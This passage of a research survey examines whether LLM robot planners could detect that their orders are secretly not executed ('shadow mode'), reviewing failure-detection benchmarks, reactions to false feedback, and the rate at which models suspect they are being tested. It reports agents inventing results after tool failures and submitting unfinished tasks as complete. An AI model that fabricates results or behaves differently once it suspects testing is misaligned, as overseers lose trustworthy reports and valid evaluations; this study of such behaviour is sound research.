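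A planner might still fail to discover from its own records that its orders aren't being carried out. Suppose it orders the mug or the sponge equally often, and the teleoperator picks up the same object 70% of the time and the other object otherwise. The orders then carry about 0.12 bits of information about the results, although they cause none of them. The planner's and teleoperator's choices often agree because both see the same counter and have the same task. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment measures causal influence, so anyone who calculates it from recorded data has to rule out a common cause first. A planner at work can't easily do so, because it chooses its orders in response to the scene that the teleoperator also sees.

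Researchers can estimate a related quantity for language models. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, trained a program on records of models playing text games and using websites and software tools. The program scores how well it can match a later observation to the current one, once with the model's action and once without it. The difference between the scores estimates how much the actions mattered. In two simple games where the researchers could calculate the correct values, the estimates followed them closely, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Actions the rules did not allow, such as walking into a box, scored much lower than valid ones.

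An order in shadow mode resembles a step into that box, so a similar program might find the difference in a planner's logs. But Song and colleagues made their estimates from outside, with separately trained networks and 800 recorded runs of the games. Their results don't show that a language model could make the same estimate about itself during a task.

### Where a real planner departs from the calculation

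The planner in the worked examples knows s exactly. A real planner may have little idea how skilled its low-level policy is in a new kitchen, and an unskilled policy can explain a run of failures just as well as shadow mode does. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the policy succeeds only 10% of the time. With the other numbers unchanged and q at 0.1, three mismatches raise the probability of shadow mode to about 8%, compared with 48% when s was known. A poor policy is by far the most probable explanation, at about 83%.

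The planner also has to recognise mismatches. If it misread one result in five, in either direction, a working robot would appear to succeed 68% of the time, and a shadow run with q at 0.1 would appear to produce matches 26% of the time. Because the two rates would be closer together, three apparent mismatches would put the probability of a shadow run at only about 11%. Experimenters have measured how often current models misread results.

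Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the results are independent given whether the robot obeys. Repeated attempts at one object are not independent. If the mug is too slippery for the gripper, the second and third failures are expected after the first and add no evidence. The three failures then count as one mismatch, which leaves the probability of shadow mode at about 4%. Failures on three unrelated objects would bring it closer to the 48% obtained by multiplying all three ratios.

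Finally, evidence builds up only if the planner keeps it. A planner that started afresh at every step would never get beyond the same 4%, however many mismatches occurred. The planners in the sorting experiment by Wang and colleagues had slightly more to go on, because their prompts could include the most recent plan and its results, but nothing older.

A language model's ability to infer from sensor data that a robot is moving can depend on memory. In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the sensor data from a wheeled robot and repeatedly asked what kind of thing it was and how it moved. A separate exploration program drove the robot. With access to its earlier answers, the model went from calling itself a "static sensing unit" to describing a mobile indoor robot.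 Without them, its answers became incoherent, and another language model's scores for them varied between 0 and 5 out of 5, most of all on the question of movement.

The model in that experiment also treated movement it had not chosen as its own. This is limited evidence, because the researchers had asked it to describe itself as the thing that was moving, and it had given no orders that the movement could contradict.

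Even an agent with good information may weigh it badly. In *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021) put 103 people in a position much like a planner's beside a teleoperator. Each participant made repeated choices alongside a learning program that appeared to be another player. Only one of the two controlled the outcome at any time, and control switched between them every 20 to 30 rounds. If the player in control made the better choice, it brought a reward 80% of the time.

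The participants knew these basic rules and could see the other player's choices, which a planner could only guess from the movement of the arm. Every few rounds, the researchers asked who had caused the outcome. The participants were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that compared the likelihood of each outcome under the two possible controllers, and included a bias, described their answers best. After a reward, people gave too much weight to the possibility that they had been in control, and after a loss too little. A planner with the same bias would rate its own control as most likely just after the teleoperator had done what it ordered.

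## How well models recognise that a step was not completed

A planner must notice that individual steps have not happened before it can suspect that its orders have no effect. Researchers usually test this ability by showing a model a recording of a robot and the instruction it was given, then asking whether the robot succeeded. In one test drawn from 14 collections of recordings, the best model was wrong about one time in four. Most mismatches in shadow mode should be easier to see than the hardest failures in that test, but these tests leave out much of what a planner would need to do.

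### Early failure detectors

Language models in 2023 could not process recordings of a robot directly, so *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) used software to turn them into text. The text listed the objects in view, their positions, what the gripper held and what a microphone had picked up. After each subgoal, the software prompted GPT-4 to judge whether the subgoal was satisfied. At the first "no", it supplied the history up to that moment and requested the cause. If every subgoal had succeeded but the task had still failed, it prompted GPT-4 to identify what was wrong with the plan.

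Researchers tested GPT-4 on RoboFail, a set of 100 failures in a simulated kitchen and 30 in a real toy kitchen. For steps that the robot carried out badly, human judges accepted 88.4% of GPT-4's explanations in simulation, where the software had perfect object labels, and 68.8% on the real robot. GPT-4 placed the failure at the right time in 96.0% of cases in simulation and 93.8% on the real robot. Without sound, the real-robot figures fell to 50.0% for explanations and 68.8% for timing, since a falling object is often easier to hear than to see. RoboFail contains no successful runs, so these scores don't measure how often GPT-4 raises false alarms.

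*DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) checked each step while the robot was carrying it out, whereas REFLECT looked back at a finished run. When the language model instructed a robot to carry a box to a table, it also wrote a condition that should hold on the way, such as "robot holds box". Every 0.2 seconds, a vision-language model gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the condition held. After a "no", the robot abandoned the step, and the planner received the broken condition and chose a new step.

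Guo and colleagues simulated an arm stacking blocks, with placement errors of up to 3 cm and a 10% chance each second of dropping the block. DoReMi completed 55% of the stacks. SayCan, which received no feedback, completed 21%, and a version of Huang and colleagues' planner that received feedback only at the end of each step completed 34%. That version completed 64% when the feedback was perfect, so many of its failures came from misreading the scene.

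To recognise its own effects, a planner needs a prediction of what a working robot would show, and a condition like "robot holds box" provides one. If a logging program reported that a motionless robot had picked up the box, an accurate check of that condition would contradict the report within a fifth of a second of the next order.

REFLECT and DoReMi could detect only what their designers or language models had specified in advance. In *REPLAN*, Skreta, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out that REFLECT needs a prepared list of object states and sensor labels, and that DoReMi's yes-or-no questions can miss an unexpected obstacle. Their planner asks a vision-language model its own questions after a failure, and can find, for example, that a lemon is already in the bowl where the apple should go. Newer planners, such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, process video directly, so they don't need observations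 translated into text.

In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) instead trained a vision-language model specifically to say whether a step had succeeded and, if not, why. They built the training data with FailGen, a program that takes successful runs in a simulator and alters them so that they fail in one of seven ways. For instance, the gripper may stay open or lose its grip, or the arm may go to the wrong object or perform the steps out of order. The resulting dataset had about 49,000 pairs of images and questions from 79 tasks.

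| Test set | AHA | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks in the same simulator | 70.2% | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| A different simulator | 100% | 68.8% | 97.1% |
| Real robots (RoboFail) | 64.3% | 55.4% | 57.1% |

The table shows the share of correct answers about whether the step had succeeded. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) extended the method by generating failures from real recordings as well as simulated ones, and by including faulty plans. Later tests, however, suggest that such specialised models learn the recordings they are trained on better than they learn to recognise failure in general.

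### Current models and their two kinds of error

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources. For each attempt, the model received the instruction and the recording and answered whether the robot had succeeded. About three quarters of the failures were neither staged nor edited.

The researchers scored the answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures a model recognises as failures and the share of successes it recognises as successes. A model that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores 0.5. The table below shows six of the 13 models. The last column covers the 30 real failures in RoboFail, where the only possible error is to miss one.

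| Model | Mean balanced accuracy | Contact-rich assembly | RoboFail failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.75 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.69 | 0.49 | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 | 47% |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.53 | 70% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average but still accepted most of RoboFail's failures as successes. Thirty recordings are too few for a precise rate, and the same model missed 43% of the failures when Navasardyan and colleagues ran it again for a later comparison. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that a vision-language observer accepted 61 of 101 failed runs in RoboTwin 2.0, a robot simulation platform.

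To see why models miss failures, Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning traces of Gemma-4-31B-it. The model often identified the relevant detail, expressed uncertainty, and then answered "success" anyway. In one trace it considered whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its edge, but reached no conclusion. In another it reported an apple inside a bowl, although the robot had dropped the apple on the way and the bowl was empty. This reading was informal and covered a small share of the errors. The researchers also measured the length of the traces, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones.

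RoboFAC-7B detected every failure in RoboFail because it labels almost every recording a failure. On a balanced set of 60 recordings, it flagged all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes. A planner using such a detector would usually receive a failure report even when the robot had completed the step.

General-purpose models can raise false alarms too. *PLanAR* (2026) tested eight models at running a robot that sorts objects, and scored each part of the job separately. Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% at checking whether an action had worked, Gemini 3 Pro 98.4% and GPT-5.2 only 58.2%. The weaker checkers might report an empty gripper after a successful pick, and the robot that relied on GPT-5.2 finished almost no tasks. Gemini 3 Flash probably did so much better here than in FailBench because it faced one laboratory's sorting task instead of recordings from 14 sources.

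Sentinel is a monitor that combines a vision-language model with a statistical check for erratic movement. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that it detected 88% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful runs. The tests covered a small number of tasks and used older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

Specialised training has not solved the problem. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialist detectors with the general models they were trained from, and all five did worse. Guardian came closest, scoring 0.627 against its general model's 0.629, but only because it did well on two sources that its own developers had created. Without those, it scored 0.596 and the general model 0.639. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a new detector on a robot model that was in the detector's training data. On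 robots from other laboratories, the detector ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 89.0% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the model it was built from.

### What these error rates mean for a planner in shadow mode

Models most often miss small failures, such as a peg stopping just short of its hole or a gripper closing on nothing. No model in FailBench scored above 0.60 on contact-rich assembly. Models do much better when they can judge the result by seeing which object moved. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on a set of bin-picking recordings. In 61 of the 67 failures in that set, the robot ran out of time.

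Shadow mode mostly produces visible mismatches. If the planner orders "pick up the mug" and the arm stays still or opens a drawer instead, the planner does not need to judge contact precisely. Navasardyan and colleagues also noticed, again informally, that models usually catch a robot handling the wrong object. A current planner would therefore probably recognise more of these mismatches than the average of 0.77 suggests. However, their recordings show only arms at tables, so it is unknown how well the models would judge a robot that drives around a kitchen.

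A cautious estimate would assume that a planner misreads 23% of its results, whether or not the step was completed. In the previous section's example of a teleoperator who rarely does what the planner ordered, three apparent mismatches would then raise the probability of shadow mode to only about 9%. The planner would need about 15 orders, instead of four, to reach 50%.

A planner biased towards reporting success could miss 40% of mismatches but misread only 6% of matches, and still have the same balanced accuracy of 0.77. It would notice fewer mismatches in shadow mode, but each one would be stronger evidence because false alarms would be rare. Three such mismatches would raise the probability to about 26%.

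These estimates may already be out of date. FailBench does not include ER 2, any Claude model or any GPT model newer than GPT-4o.

### Google's figures for Gemini Robotics ER 2

Google has published its own measurements of how well ER 2 follows a task on video. The model put 57.4% of frames in the correct progress band, out of five bands running from 0–20% to 80–100%. Hansen and Xu also tested whether it could pinpoint a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. It did so with 91.3% accuracy, and its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds.

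Google's *Video understanding* gives developers separate prompts for estimating a task's progress and for finding the moment it was completed. With the first, the model watches a video and identifies the progress band the task has reached by the final frame. With the second, it gives the time of completion in seconds, or "null" if the task was not completed.

A full cup looks different from a half-full one, and a model with the whole video can compare the frames before and after the change. Nothing visible happens when a robot passes from 39% to 41% of tying a rubbish bag, so the model has to estimate how much work remains, and an answer in the neighbouring band is still wrong. Guessing would also score only about 20% if the bands were equally common. Hansen and Xu do not say how close to the true moment an answer had to be to count as correct, so the gap between 57.4% and 91.3% does not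 precisely measure how much harder one task is than the other.

Finding an event is closer to what a planner in shadow mode would have to do, since "the mug left the counter" is an event. If the robot stands still, that event never happens, and the correct answer is "null". The 91.3% does not show how often ER 2 answers "null" when it should. Nobody outside Google appears to have checked either figure.

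Both prompts also give the model only a video and a question. A working planner would receive software reports too, and these can override what it sees. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), a single false "task complete" line made a Qwen model reverse a correct verdict.

### How MoMaStage checks a step and repairs the plan

In a complete system, detecting a failure is useful only if it changes what the planner does next. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *MoMaStage* for a mobile robot with two arms. Its planner is an ordinary vision-language model with no extra training.

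MoMaStage describes the robot's state by which part of the room it is in and what each of its two grippers holds. Each skill has conditions that must be true before it starts and a change it should produce. To pick up the blue plate with its left arm, for example, the robot must be where the plate is and its left gripper must be free. Afterwards, the left gripper should hold the plate.

The planner receives the instruction, camera images and a map of which skills can follow which, then proposes a sequence of skills. Before the robot moves, a program goes through the sequence step by step, tracking the three facts. If it finds a conflict, it returns the faulty step and the reason, such as the left gripper already being full, and the planner corrects that part.

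Once the robot is moving, most checks use its own sensors. Joint readings, the width of the gripper opening and touch sensors can often confirm a grasp without the planner. The software uses the vision-language model to inspect the scene only if these readings are inconclusive or if the skill was supposed to change the scene.

A divergence is any difference between the state the skill should have produced and the state the robot observes. If the left gripper should be holding the blue plate but is empty, the software sends the planner the actual state and prompts it for a route from there to the remaining steps, without repeating completed steps. The planner can add small movements, such as opening the gripper and grasping again, putting down an object the robot should not be holding, or pulling back the arm. The checking program then examines the new sequence. If the problem lies outside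 the three facts, as when an object has left the workspace, the system reports that it can't recover.

On a real robot, MoMaStage completed 90% of short tasks, 80% of medium tasks and 6 of 10 long tasks, which averaged 17 steps. A correct sequence that a person wrote in advance, with no way to repair it, failed by the 16th step in every long trial. In simulation, where many low-level skills failed, few robots finished the longest tasks even with repairs.

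None of the three facts in MoMaStage's description of the world records who moved the arm, so the system could mistake shadow mode for an ordinary execution error. If the robot stood still after an order to pick up the plate, its sensors would report an empty gripper in the same part of the room. The three facts can express that state, so the system would treat it as a failed grasp and request a repair, which would not move the robot either. If a teleoperator picked up a sponge instead, the planner would receive a report that the left gripper held an unexpected object, and might order the robot to put it down.

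### Why a high score would not settle the matter

The tests of failure detection mostly cover one attempt at a time, so they can't show whether a planner would connect failures across several orders. FailBench never links one recording with the next. REFLECT gave GPT-4 the history of a whole run, but only to find what had gone wrong within that run.

The researchers also asked the models directly whether the step had been completed. A planner at work is usually choosing its next step, and would have to check the last one without being asked. The scores therefore show how well a model judges completion when asked, but it could be much less likely to make the check on its own. MoMaStage and DoReMi avoid this problem by having software prompt the check.

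Finally, none of the tests covers cases in which the robot never received its order, including those in which nobody sent one. Navasardyan and colleagues ask only whether the attempt succeeded. RoboFail divides its failures into bad execution and bad plans, and AHA's seven categories all describe something the arm did wrong. Google's prompt lets ER 2 answer that a task was not completed, but not explain why.

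Some of the recordings nevertheless resemble shadow mode. In about a third of FailBench's attempts, a person was steering the arm. If that person did what the instruction described, the correct answer is "success", regardless of who was in control. Some other benchmarks create failures by pairing a successful recording with a different instruction. The correct answer is then "failure", even though the arm did what its operator wanted. This is close to what a planner would see if a competent teleoperator ignored its instructions.

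The closest case is in AHA's training data. FailGen produces an incomplete grasp by leaving out the command that closes the gripper. The arm reaches the object, the gripper stays open, and the label describes a gripper that failed to close. A model trained on these examples learns to report a missing command as a bad grasp.

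## What planners do when feedback is wrong or orders keep failing

Several experiments have tested what planners do when the result they see doesn't match their order, either because the feedback was false or late or because the order could not succeed. The planners usually retried, tried something else or gave up. Those that stopped because the robot could not move had received a message explaining why it couldn't.

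### A puzzle with reversed results

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, tested language models on a Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle whose parts block one another. The physical version has two sliding bars and two rotating parts, each with two positions. The model has to find out by trial how the position of each part affects whether the others can move, and it solves the puzzle by moving the leftmost rotating part. At each of up to 20 steps, the model named a part, a robot arm tried to move it, and the model received a new observation.

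OpenAI's o1 made the choices on the real robot. It had ten trials with colour images, ten with colour images and depth, and ten with an exact text description of every part's position. It solved 80% of the puzzles with each type of input, but it reached that level after 11 steps with colour images and 15 with the exact text. A simple strategy based on how people solve such puzzles, which also used the exact positions, solved every puzzle.

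In an average trial, o1 misread the results of 21.7% of its actions from colour images and 26.8% when depth was added. It still misread 4.9% when text told it the exact results. Zenkri and Brock think the most plausible explanation is that it hallucinated changes that the text contradicted. A correct success flag therefore doesn't guarantee that the planner will take the result into account.

Oddly, o1 was slowest when its information was most accurate. Zenkri and Brock suspected that its reading errors had helped it by accident, so they deliberately added errors in a simulated Lockbox, this time with GPT-4o. With a set probability, the software showed GPT-4o that a part had stayed still when it had moved, or that it had moved when it was blocked. This false feedback did not change the actual state of the puzzle. They tried seven probabilities from 0 to 60%, with 30 trials at each.

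GPT-4o solved 23.3% of the puzzles with accurate feedback. Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that (roughly two thirds) when the software reversed 40% of the results, and fell again when more were reversed. A model that used its feedback well should do worse when 40% of it is false. GPT-4o did better, which suggests that it used accurate feedback poorly and hardly treated each result as evidence of whether its orders had worked.

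Less repetition may explain the improvement. With accurate feedback, GPT-4o repeated a sequence of at least three actions, called an action loop, in about 80% of trials. Loops were about 26% less common when the software reversed 40% of the results, and success was generally lower where loops were more common. When a blocked part stays where it is, the model gets the same description and has no new information to prompt a different choice, but a false report can break the loop. Zenkri and Brock call this a plausible mechanism, not a direct explanation of the physical results, which came from a different model. They also used only one puzzle layout and acknowledge that both models are out of date.

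A robot that stands still in shadow mode would give its planner the same observation after every order, the kind of feedback that seems to have kept GPT-4o in loops. But an important difference is that in the Lockbox, the models' actions always reached the puzzle and only the reports were false. The paper describes no case in which a model questioned those reports. Such a doubt could have appeared in the short reason o1 wrote for each choice, but the published analysis covers misread results and repeated actions, not the content of those reasons.

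### Current models and blocked bolts

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on a similar puzzle in a simulated kitchen. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, attempted ten tasks in which a robot has to discover something before it can finish. Unlike most planners, the models also steered the robot by giving gripper positions and driving speeds, with no low-level policy to handle grasping.

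After each command, the software returned the time, any error message and whether it had accepted the command. It did not report whether the command had achieved anything. The models had to judge that from camera images and readings of the robot's position, and the prompt warned them that the robot might not reach the targets they commanded. The models kept a full text record of their commands and reasoning, with images from the two most recent observations.

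In the Puzzle Box task, sliding bolts lock the lid of a box, and some bolts block others. In some runs a cover hides which bolt blocks which, so the model can find the right order only by pulling bolts and watching what moves. The table compares runs with and without the cover on puzzles of the same length.

| Model | Success without cover | Success with cover | Mean decisions without cover | Mean decisions with cover |
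|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 96.4% | 85 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.4% | 36.8% | 94 | 176 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.2% | 60.1% | 106 | 150 |

GPT-6 Astra needed more decisions with the cover on but succeeded about as often. Opus 5.5 did much worse. In 12 of 26 failures, it pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan. The 26 failures seem to be unmet requirements rather than failed runs, since Opus 5.5 failed only 16 of its 50 Puzzle Box runs. Each percentage in the table comes from fewer than 50 runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra with the cover on is large.

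Some current models can therefore repeat an order that keeps failing, while others use the failure to choose a better one. But GPT-6 Astra's success doesn't show that it would detect shadow mode. The task description told the models that a part moves only when nothing blocks it, so they already had the correct explanation for a stuck bolt. The arm also moved when they commanded it. Liu and colleagues classified the failures by applying fixed rules to the logs rather than by reading the models' reasoning, so their analysis would have missed any suspicion a model had that its commands were being ignored.

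The models also differed in how they ended runs that were going badly. Across all ten tasks, Opus 5.5 stopped in 48.6% of runs, and it had not reached the goal in any of them. GPT-6 Astra rarely stopped, but in 61.8% of runs it submitted the result when the task was unfinished or wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol used up its 200 decisions in 21.6% of runs. In shadow mode, similar behavior could produce a log that ends early, ends with a false claim of completion, or contains a long list of further attempts.

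A planner often has good reason to attribute failures to the robot. In tests of single skills, three models opened a drawer or cabinet in only 30 to 60% of attempts, even though they already had all the information they needed. If the expected success rate were 50%, three failures in a row would raise the probability of shadow mode from 1% to about 6%, compared with 48% in the earlier example, where the rate was 80%. The same models opened 75 to 90% of the compartments they tried during full tasks, possibly because they had adapted to the controls by then. Failures early in a run are therefore especially weak evidence that nobody is carrying out the orders.

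Physical faults can also make a correct plan fail, regardless of its source. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) made a simulated arm lose its grip, receive outdated positions or aim beyond its reach. Under these faults, Llama-3 and a fixed script succeeded in the same 33 of 60 episodes, and the failures in the other 27 were due to the robot rather than the plan.

After a failure, models can often find another approach without help. In *From Language to Action* (2026), language models replanned after trying to put an object in an occupied space or pick one up with a full gripper. Models with around 24 billion parameters had more trouble, either failing to string actions together coherently or generating text in an endless loop. A small planner that repeats itself in shadow mode may therefore be showing an ordinary weakness that could also appear on a working robot.

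### When a message explains why the robot has stopped

Real robots sometimes stop carrying out their planners' orders for reasons unrelated to a test. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes one case, in which OpenAI's o3 controlled a one-armed wheeled robot that moved tools between three tables. When a user asked for a tool to screw with, o3 chose a screwdriver, but the planned grasp would have driven the arm into the table, and the user pressed the emergency stop.

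The robot's software reported the stop as an event. When o3 next checked for events, it inferred that it could not continue and issued no more arm orders until the user released the stop. Then o3 tried to pick up the screwdriver again, but changed its plan when the user asked for the power drill instead.

For a while, o3 was in almost the same position as a planner in shadow mode with a motionless robot, and it correctly concluded that its orders were not being carried out. But it had a message about the emergency stop, so the episode doesn't show that o3 could have reached the same conclusion from a series of failed grasps.

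Every skill in that system returns a short text such as "success", "failure" or a specific error. Lima and colleagues consider this text essential because without it the model may invent a plausible but incorrect cause. Their report is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It does suggest that a planner in shadow mode, with no explanation for its failures, might confidently blame a slippery mug or an unreachable handle.

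That system's instructions would also discourage the planner from giving up. The planner's prompt forbids inaction while a user's command is unfulfilled. A second model, o4-mini, reads the log and can prompt the planner to continue if it has only talked about the task. It lets the planner stop when repeated physical failures have blocked progress, and the system then reports the cause. Under these instructions, a planner in shadow mode would probably keep issuing orders for some time, whether or not it had begun to doubt them.

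A planner's response to a failure can depend heavily on the wording of the message it receives. In *BT-Agent*, Hübel, Lilja and colleagues (2026) ran a small language model on board a Spot robot and deliberately interrupted its movements. When the software reported a timeout, the model treated it as an ordinary failure and ordered the robot to try again. When a simulated low battery made the robot sit down and refuse to move, the model reported the problem and did not retry. The robot had stopped partway through an order in both cases, but the model responded according to the reason it was given. The researchers ran each condition only three times.

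### Delayed effects and outdated reports

A device can carry out every command and still appear to have failed. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with household devices such as smart lights. The researchers' software sent commands to real lights and checked the results at set times, in some trials only a twentieth of a second after the command. A camera monitored the lights independently. The researchers ran 240 trials with a fixed list of commands and 32 with a language-model planner that chose its own actions. A simulator had predicted success in every trial.

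| Check | Failures with fixed commands (240 trials) | Failures with a live planner (32 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| State read as the command finished | 240 | 32 |
| State reported by the software at the set time | 20 | 4 |
| Light level seen by the camera at the set time | 42 | 12 |
| Result after the light had settled | 0 | 0 |

All the lights eventually switched as ordered, but the result of a check depended on when and how it was made. When the planner read a light's state as each command finished, it always got the old state. The failures recorded by the camera lasted less than a second and came from lights that had not yet gone dark after being ordered off. A robot arm takes much longer than a light to carry out an order, so a planner that checks too soon will see many mismatches even when the robot is working properly.

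A television in the same study was harder to interpret. When somebody switched it on by other means, the software kept reporting that it was off, for at least about 160 seconds in the two clearest cases. Orders to turn on the television from cold failed, but repeated orders sometimes worked, and a successful order also corrected the report. An agent would therefore have been wrong to decide after two failures that its orders were not reaching the television.

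Device software also differs in when it reports success. At two other sites, the lamp software reported a change only after the lamp had confirmed it, and Zhan and colleagues found no false reports there. Other software at one of those sites reported changes 50 to 500 milliseconds before they happened. A planner that has no information about which kind of software it is using can't determine how reliable a success message is. The study measured the devices and the reports from outside, so it doesn't show whether the planner detected any of these mismatches.

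### Orders that have no effect

Another experiment by Hübel and colleagues comes closest to testing silently dropped orders. They wrote text versions of 161 robot tasks and added faults to some of the robot's actions. The robot might fail to move, press a button without activating it, or report that it had arrived when it was at the wrong viewpoint. Some faults came with a failure message, but others came with a false report of success, so the model had to use other information to detect them.

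The faults lowered the success rate of Hübel and colleagues' system by 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on which of four Qwen models it used. With the largest model, the rate fell from 67.7% to 59.2%. In separate runs, two agents using the same small model met the same blocked route. One moved to a different viewpoint and finished the task, while the other retried the blocked approach and later repeated failed photographs until it ran out of steps. Hübel and colleagues don't give separate results for each fault, so it is unclear how the models responded when the robot reported success but had not completed the action. The models also had working actions between the faults, whereas a planner in shadow mode would have none.

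*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models as software agents on tasks such as managing files and booking travel. In each faulty trial, one tool call returned either an explicit error or a believable but false value. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a false value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no added fault, partly because the tools produced errors of their own.

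Telling the models to check every result did not change how often they noticed problems. Kraishan cites earlier work by Sun and colleagues in which a short warning did help, so the effect may depend on the wording or the task. Models built to reason at length noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions of the same models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. A planner may therefore adapt to a failed order without stating that anything went wrong.

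*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar difference between obvious and hidden faults. In 6 to 26% of runs with a faulty tool, the agent confidently stated a result it had never obtained. This happened most often with partial data, in up to 38% of runs, while a flat refusal usually led the agent to admit failure. Agents that invented a result had usually accepted the faulty data when they first saw it. A planner that behaves the same way would question a logging program less often when it returns "success" than when it returns an error. But these agents had no camera, and a planner with live images could see that the mug had not moved.

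In shadow mode, a program can also report failure even though the ordered result has appeared. If the teleoperator picks up the mug just after the planner orders the pickup and the program returns an error, the planner may repeat the order. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies the software equivalent, in which an action takes effect but the agent receives an error or a timeout. Agents that retried without checking could carry out the action twice. A small program that checked for the intended result before allowing a retry made them more reliable.

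Researchers have also described the fault that a fixed success message would create in shadow mode. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) calls it a silent no-op, in which a tool returns success without changing anything, and notes that it leads to infinite loops. The paper leaves testing this fault to future work. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) includes changes that a tool ignores among its silent failures, apparently also without testing them. It proposes reading the value back to see whether it has changed. A robot planner could do the same by looking at the mug again.

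*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes software that would make dropped orders easy to identify. The model predicts what it will see after each action and compares this with the next observation. The software separately records what the model proposed, which commands it sent to the robot and what happened. In shadow mode, this record would show no commands sent, but the planner would see only the difference between its prediction and the next image.

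A planner could notice every such difference and still not suspect the connection. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) scores agents on whether they recognise that their last action had no effect. An agent receives full marks if it says so and then deliberately retries, changes its method or waits. A planner in shadow mode could therefore earn full marks after every order without ever considering that none of its orders were being carried out.

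## What models write when they suspect a test or see their orders fail

The clearest evidence that a planner had concluded nobody was carrying out its orders would be its reasoning trace. The orders alone would be ambiguous. A planner that stops asking the robot to pick up a mug, for example, may have concluded that the gripper doesn't work or that the whole connection has failed. Published traces show models suspecting tests and complaining about repeated failures, but no trace found so far shows a robot planner concluding that its orders never reached the robot.

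### How often robot planners suspect a test

The best evidence on robot planners comes from SayDo, Alt's benchmark of harmless-sounding instructions with hidden hazards. It has 11,480 episodes in six settings. In four, the model gave a single answer or wrote a complete plan. The other two were closed loops, with feedback from a written sensor log in one and from camera frames of a simulated arm in the other.

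In hazardous-task episodes with visible reasoning, the models suspected a test in 19% of single-answer and complete-plan episodes and 6% of closed-loop episodes. The table breaks these figures down by model.

| Model | Single answer or complete plan | Closed loop, sensor log | Closed loop, simulated arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 213 of 440 (48%) | 10 of 110 (9%) | 32 of 110 (29%) |
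| Kimi K3 | 69 of 440 (16%) | 6 of 110 (5%) | 10 of 110 (9%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 of 440 (12%) | 0 of 110 | 2 of 110 (2%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0 of 383 | 0 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 of 47 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 29 | 1 of 17 | 0 of 29 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced almost two thirds of the suspicious episodes. The last three rows are hard to compare with the others because Claude Fable 5.2 returned only summaries of its reasoning and the GPT models rarely returned any.

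DeepSeek suspected tests less often in closed loops, even though its reasoning was longer there. It wrote about 2,000 words in a typical episode with the simulated arm, compared with 800 to 1,400 in the single-answer and complete-plan settings. This may be partly because the closed loop looked more like ordinary work. In early versions of the benchmark, models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before each hazardous one. With the simulated arm, the models carried out these first tasks themselves and could see that their commands worked. A planner in shadow mode would see its commands appear to work only when the active controller happened to do what the planner had ordered.

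The models rarely wrote that the scene was simulated, even though the camera frames did not look like photographs. They either missed this clue or detected it without mentioning it.

### How the suspicions were counted

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, read each trace without seeing the prompt or the outcome and judged whether the writer suspected a test. To check these labels, Alt had the same model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each label all the traces with a revised prompt. Under that prompt, tentative remarks such as "this could be a test" also counted as suspicion. Remarks about a simulated environment were recorded separately and did not count on their own.

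The three sets of labels agreed on 97 to 98% of episodes. Most episodes contain no suspicion, so labellers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was between 0.85 and 0.92, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. In the 2,326 hazardous-task episodes covered by all three sets, the sets contained 299, 353 and 365 cases of suspicion. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which produced the third set, returned no label for 1,779 traces because its provider's content filter blocked nearly all of those requests. Most of the missing labels are for traces from DeepSeek and Kimi K3, where they matter most.

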